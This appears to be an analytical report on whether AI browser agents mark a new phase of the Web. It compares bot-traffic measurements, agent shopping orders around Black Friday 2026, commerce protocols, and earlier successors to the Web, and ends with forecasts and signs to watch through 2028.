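The first row comes from PPC Land, which reports that people made 43.5 per cent of page requests in 2025. Unless Cloudflare has since changed its method, bots were already ahead a year before Prince's announcement. Thales reports that bots overtook people in 2023, but it counts traffic on the logins and checkouts it protects, where bots concentrate. Fastly's figure, from The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026), is close to Cloudflare's count of all requests.

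The October rise also calls for some caution. TechnologyChecker found that the bot share jumped by about two percentage points on 24 September, and did so on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A change in how Cloudflare classifies traffic would explain this better than a sudden change in behaviour.

Most of these bots are not agents. *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (Elbeyoglu, 2026) reports that only 3.9 per cent of AI bots' requests in October were to fetch pages for a user's question. The share was 2.1 per cent in September 2025, according to *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026). AI bots and Googlebot together made about 9 per cent of page requests in 2025, so fetches for users were roughly 0.2 per cent of all page requests. They have grown since, but probably still make up less than 1 per cent.

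That estimate leaves out most browser agents. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, tries to recognise them by their behaviour. It told MediaPost that about 2 per cent of the traffic it observed came from agents (*Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, 2026). The company's customers may not be typical of the Web, and its count will also miss agents that imitate people well enough.

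Software does much of the reading on the Web, and did so before language-model agents existed. Agents that read a page so that a person doesn't have to visit it account for perhaps 1–2% of requests.

### Who acts?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of people who use browser agents. The nearest figure is from *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that people had downloaded Muse, the assistant Meta launched in September, more than 20 million times by the end of November. Some of them will have tried it only once, and the figure leaves out people who use the agents in ChatGPT, Chrome and other products.

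Forter, a fraud-prevention company, counts orders that an agent completes for a shopper, from finding the product to paying for it. According to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), agents placed 197 times as many orders in the week of Black Friday and Cyber Monday as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

Growth figures like this start from almost nothing, and a single new product can dominate them. Muse placed 47 per cent of the agent orders Forter counted over the latest 90 days. Forter has been able to detect Muse only since 21 September (Faisal, 2026, *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week*). Part of the 16-fold rise in Forter's figures since the start of September therefore comes from Muse's launch and Forter's new ability to recognise it.

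Agents' share of all orders is still tiny, and estimates of it differ widely. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese business article, puts it at 0.4 per cent of transactions, or one in 250. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) puts it at about one in 6,150, roughly 25 times lower.

Huxiu's figures also fit poorly with Forter's. Huxiu reports that agents account for 0.4 per cent of transactions but only 0.2 per cent of the money spent. If agents spend more than twice as much per order, as Forter reports, their share of the money should be about 0.9 per cent. The figures probably cover different groups of shops. Huxiu's 0.2 per cent of the $13.1 billion that Americans spent online on Black Friday would be about $26 million.

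Much larger figures for AI shopping usually measure something else. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American shops rose 91 per cent in a year, but this traffic consists of people who clicked a link in a chatbot or AI browser. They were 72 per cent more likely to buy than other visitors, so the links are valuable to shops, but the figure doesn't show whether a person or an agent completed the purchase.

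Salesforce forecast $75.8 billion of "AI-driven" sales for the same shopping week, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026). That is more than the $48.6 billion Adobe counted for all American online shopping from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday. Salesforce probably covers more countries, and it defines "AI-driven" much more broadly. RetailWire's *Did Holiday 2025 Mark a Shift Into the ‘Agentic Shopping’ Retail Era?* (2026) explains that Salesforce's total for the 2025 season included sales that followed personalised recommendations and customer service, neither of which requires an agent to buy anything.

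More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, according to Manic. People have been much quicker to delegate this choice than the purchase itself.

### What do sites publish, and who pays?

AI bots still mostly fetch ordinary pages. HTML made up 73.0 per cent of their requests in October, according to Elbeyoglu. Between February and October, plain text rose from 4.4 to 8.4 per cent, while JSON, the format most APIs use, fell from 7.1 to 5.4 per cent. These figures cover crawlers as well as agents, so they are weak evidence of how agents book and buy.

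In Forter's data for the week of 23 November, 20 per cent of agent orders went through a commerce protocol (a published set of messages for carts and payments), such as OpenAI's ACP or Google's UCP. Agents placed the other 80 per cent by operating the shops' existing pages, according to Huxiu. WebMCP is still in browser trials.

Machine interfaces have spread faster where programmers are the customers. Osmonbekov reports that agents issue 70 per cent of the commands used to get data from the payments company Stripe, and that about a quarter of developers now design APIs mainly for agents. A company like Stripe already had a complete API, so agents could start using it without much new work, but most clinics have no comparable API.

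Payment has changed least. Adobe attributes 31.5 per cent of online revenue on Cyber Monday to paid search and 25.1 per cent to "affiliates and partners", which include social-media influencers. Both shares rose from the year before. Publishers have lost visits, but shops still spend heavily on reaching people. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that agents can't fully take part in the online economy until companies solve payments and liability.

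### Forecasts that have come due

| Forecast | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine volume will fall 25 per cent (Gartner, February 2024) | 2026 | Probably wrong |
| Bots will pass people online (Prince, March 2026) | 2027 | Already true for page requests, not for all requests |
| Bots will pass 40 per cent of all requests (TechnologyChecker, 2026) | 2027 | Open, at 39.3 per cent in October |
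| Half of registered MCP servers will require signed descriptions (Petrova and colleagues) | 2028 | Open |

The research company Gartner expected searches to fall by a quarter as people put their questions to chatbots and other virtual agents instead. Nobody outside the search companies can count every search, but a fall that large is unlikely, because Google said in 2025 that its queries were still growing, and it still sends most of the referral visits Cloudflare counts. Publishers' losses are consistent with this, since people can search as often as before and still visit fewer sites.

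Prince's forecast came true early, but only on the measure that already favoured bots. Thomas Seifert, Cloudflare's finance chief, has since predicted that machine traffic could exceed human traffic a thousandfold, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare chief says humans will soon be 'a rounding error'*. In October, bots made about two requests for every three by people, so the ratio of bot to human traffic would have to rise about 1,500-fold to reach Seifert's figure.

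### Three earlier successors to the Web

Technologists have announced successors to the Web before, starting with the Semantic Web in 2001. Chatbots were another in 2016. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promoted them as the next kind of application, and Facebook opened Messenger to them that April. Facebook counted 100,000 bots within a year, but most could handle only a narrow set of requests, and a menu or web form was often quicker. In January 2018 Facebook closed M, its own general-purpose assistant, which had relied on human staff for many tasks. Simple bots remained in use for customer service.

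Web3 followed around 2021. Its supporters wanted people to hold their money, identity and data on blockchains, so they would no longer depend on large platforms. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, built two Web3 applications and described the results in *My first impressions of web3* (2022). Nearly every such application reached the blockchain through the servers of one or two companies, because people don't want to run their own. Digital currencies tied to the dollar outlasted the boom, and agents now use them for small payments through x402.

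All three left something useful behind, but none replaced the Web. Each needed many sites or users to adopt something new before it was worth much to anyone. A browser agent doesn't have this problem, because it can book an appointment at a clinic that has never heard of it. The history is therefore a stronger argument against plans that require every clinic to publish a new interface than against browser agents. Those plans would be more plausible if somebody rewarded clinics for taking part, as search engines rewarded sites that used schema.org.

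### New phase or new client?

Cloudflare (2026) writes in its annual founders' letter that the Internet is changing more than at any time since the company launched in 2010. Yang compares agents to "an entire new category" of customer that no business will want to shut out. Nabors expects users to move to assistants and the Web built for people to become a fallback.

The best argument from proponents of the agentic Web is that agents already work on the existing Web without needing anyone's agreement. Advertising, page-view statistics and shop layouts are all designed for human visitors, so a business has to respond to agents even if it builds nothing for them. Agents account for a small share of orders, but a year ago that share was barely measurable.

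Bot counts are much weaker support for this view, because they include crawlers that copy pages such as the knee-pain article to train a model, not to carry out a task for a user. Weiss and colleagues declare that "the agentic Internet is here" because more than half of traffic is not human, but the same post attributes 52 per cent of crawler requests to AI training.

Rescorla, by contrast, regards agentic browsing as just another browser feature. A Huxiu columnist who writes as Mr. 25 similarly calls the idea that agents will replace existing e-commerce a false premise. Shops have already made paying easy, so an agent saves the customer little time there. It can save much more time on deciding what to buy, such as when comparing computers or planning a trip, and the customer can still press "Buy".

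The late-2026 figures fit this second view better. But the question remains open, because an agent that chooses the product can change a market even if a person pays and the page stays the same. Sellers would then compete for the agent's recommendation and advertisers would follow, so who pays would change greatly even if sites published almost the same content.

### Four paths

Agents may continue to use pages made for people, which is the most common arrangement today. In HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), agentic browsers produced nearly three-quarters of April's agent traffic, and most agent orders in November went through ordinary pages. This approach requires models that are reliable and cheap enough for ordinary errands, and sites that allow agents. Better models and page compilers make it easier, and the appeals court's ruling for Perplexity removed one legal obstacle,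 at least for agents that run on the user's own computer.

Sites could also add open machine interfaces that any agent could use on the same terms. Browser makers would have to agree on a standard, and sites would need a reward for maintaining the interfaces. Shopify's tools and the 20 per cent of orders that use a protocol are evidence that this could happen, but Apple's opposition to WebMCP and the record of earlier successors count against it. Nabors calls WebMCP a bridge technology, which suggests that it may matter most while agents are common but still slow on ordinary pages.

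Large companies could also build closed channels between a few assistants and a few sellers. Walmart opened its Agent Gateway to Muse in time for Black Friday (PYMNTS, *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday*, 2026), while Amazon blocks Muse and promotes its own assistant. Muse placed 53 per cent of the agent orders Forter counted in the week of Black Friday, and HUMAN Security attributes about 70 per cent of agent activity in shops to it (Prior, *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic*, 2026). With that much of the market, Meta could offer some sellers better terms than others. But Muse is less than three months old and could lose its lead as quickly as it gained it. Walmart's gateway also wouldn't be a closed channel if other agents could join on similar terms.

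Finally, attacks or blocking could confine agents to narrow tasks, such as reading public pages or buying from a short list of approved shops. The share of requests that sites refused from bots that fetch pages for users rose from 25.4 per cent in July to 34.9 per cent in October, according to Elbeyoglu. Only 24.4 per cent of the October requests succeeded, partly because many of the requested pages didn't exist. Some of the refused bots may have been impostors using a well-known agent's name. The figures also exclude agents that run in a user's own browser. A large theft through prompt injection could restrict those agents more than blocking does, because it would give banks and insurers a strong reason to forbid agents in their terms and add checks that only a person can pass.

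These paths can coexist. The patient's agent might book through North Street's ordinary form, buy a knee brace through a large shop's private channel, and ask the patient to log in to the insurer's site by hand. Small businesses will probably stay on the first path longest because it costs them nothing.

### Signs to watch through 2028

| Sign | Late 2026 | Level to watch for | What it would favour |
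|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of online orders | 0.016% to 0.4% | 5% | A new phase |
| Agent orders that use a commerce protocol | 20% | More than 50% | Machine interfaces, open or closed |
| Agent orders that use a commerce protocol | 20% | Less than 10% | Pages made for people |
| Largest agent's share of agent orders | 53% | More than 70% for a year | Closed channels |
| Refused requests from bots that fetch pages for users | 34.9% | More than 50% | Narrow tasks |

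Huxiu suggests 1, 5 and 10 per cent of transactions as the levels worth tracking. The other levels are rough judgements. Agents' share of orders would have to grow about 12-fold to reach 5 per cent if it is now 0.4 per cent, but about 300-fold if Manic's figure is right. Better agreement on today's share would therefore be nearly as informative as seeing another year of growth.

Large retailers could supply the first firm figures on sales that agents complete, and the State of AI Report suggests looking for them in the retailers' earnings calls. It also suggests looking for paid placement in agents' recommendations, which would be the clearest sign that advertising money has started to move to agents.

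Two developments would help show whether the interfaces agents use are becoming open or closed. If Safari or Firefox adopted WebMCP, a site could offer the same tools to agents in most browsers. Adoption of standards for agents could also spread beyond a few large platforms, which should be visible in Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights*, since it tracks how many of the 200,000 most popular domains have adopted them. If orders placed through agent protocols rise while that number stays low, the increase probably comes from private arrangements.

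Bots will probably make more than half of all web requests at some point, and companies that sell services for agents will probably announce it as a milestone. Crawlers that collect training data could cause this by themselves, even if no more patients use agents to book appointments.
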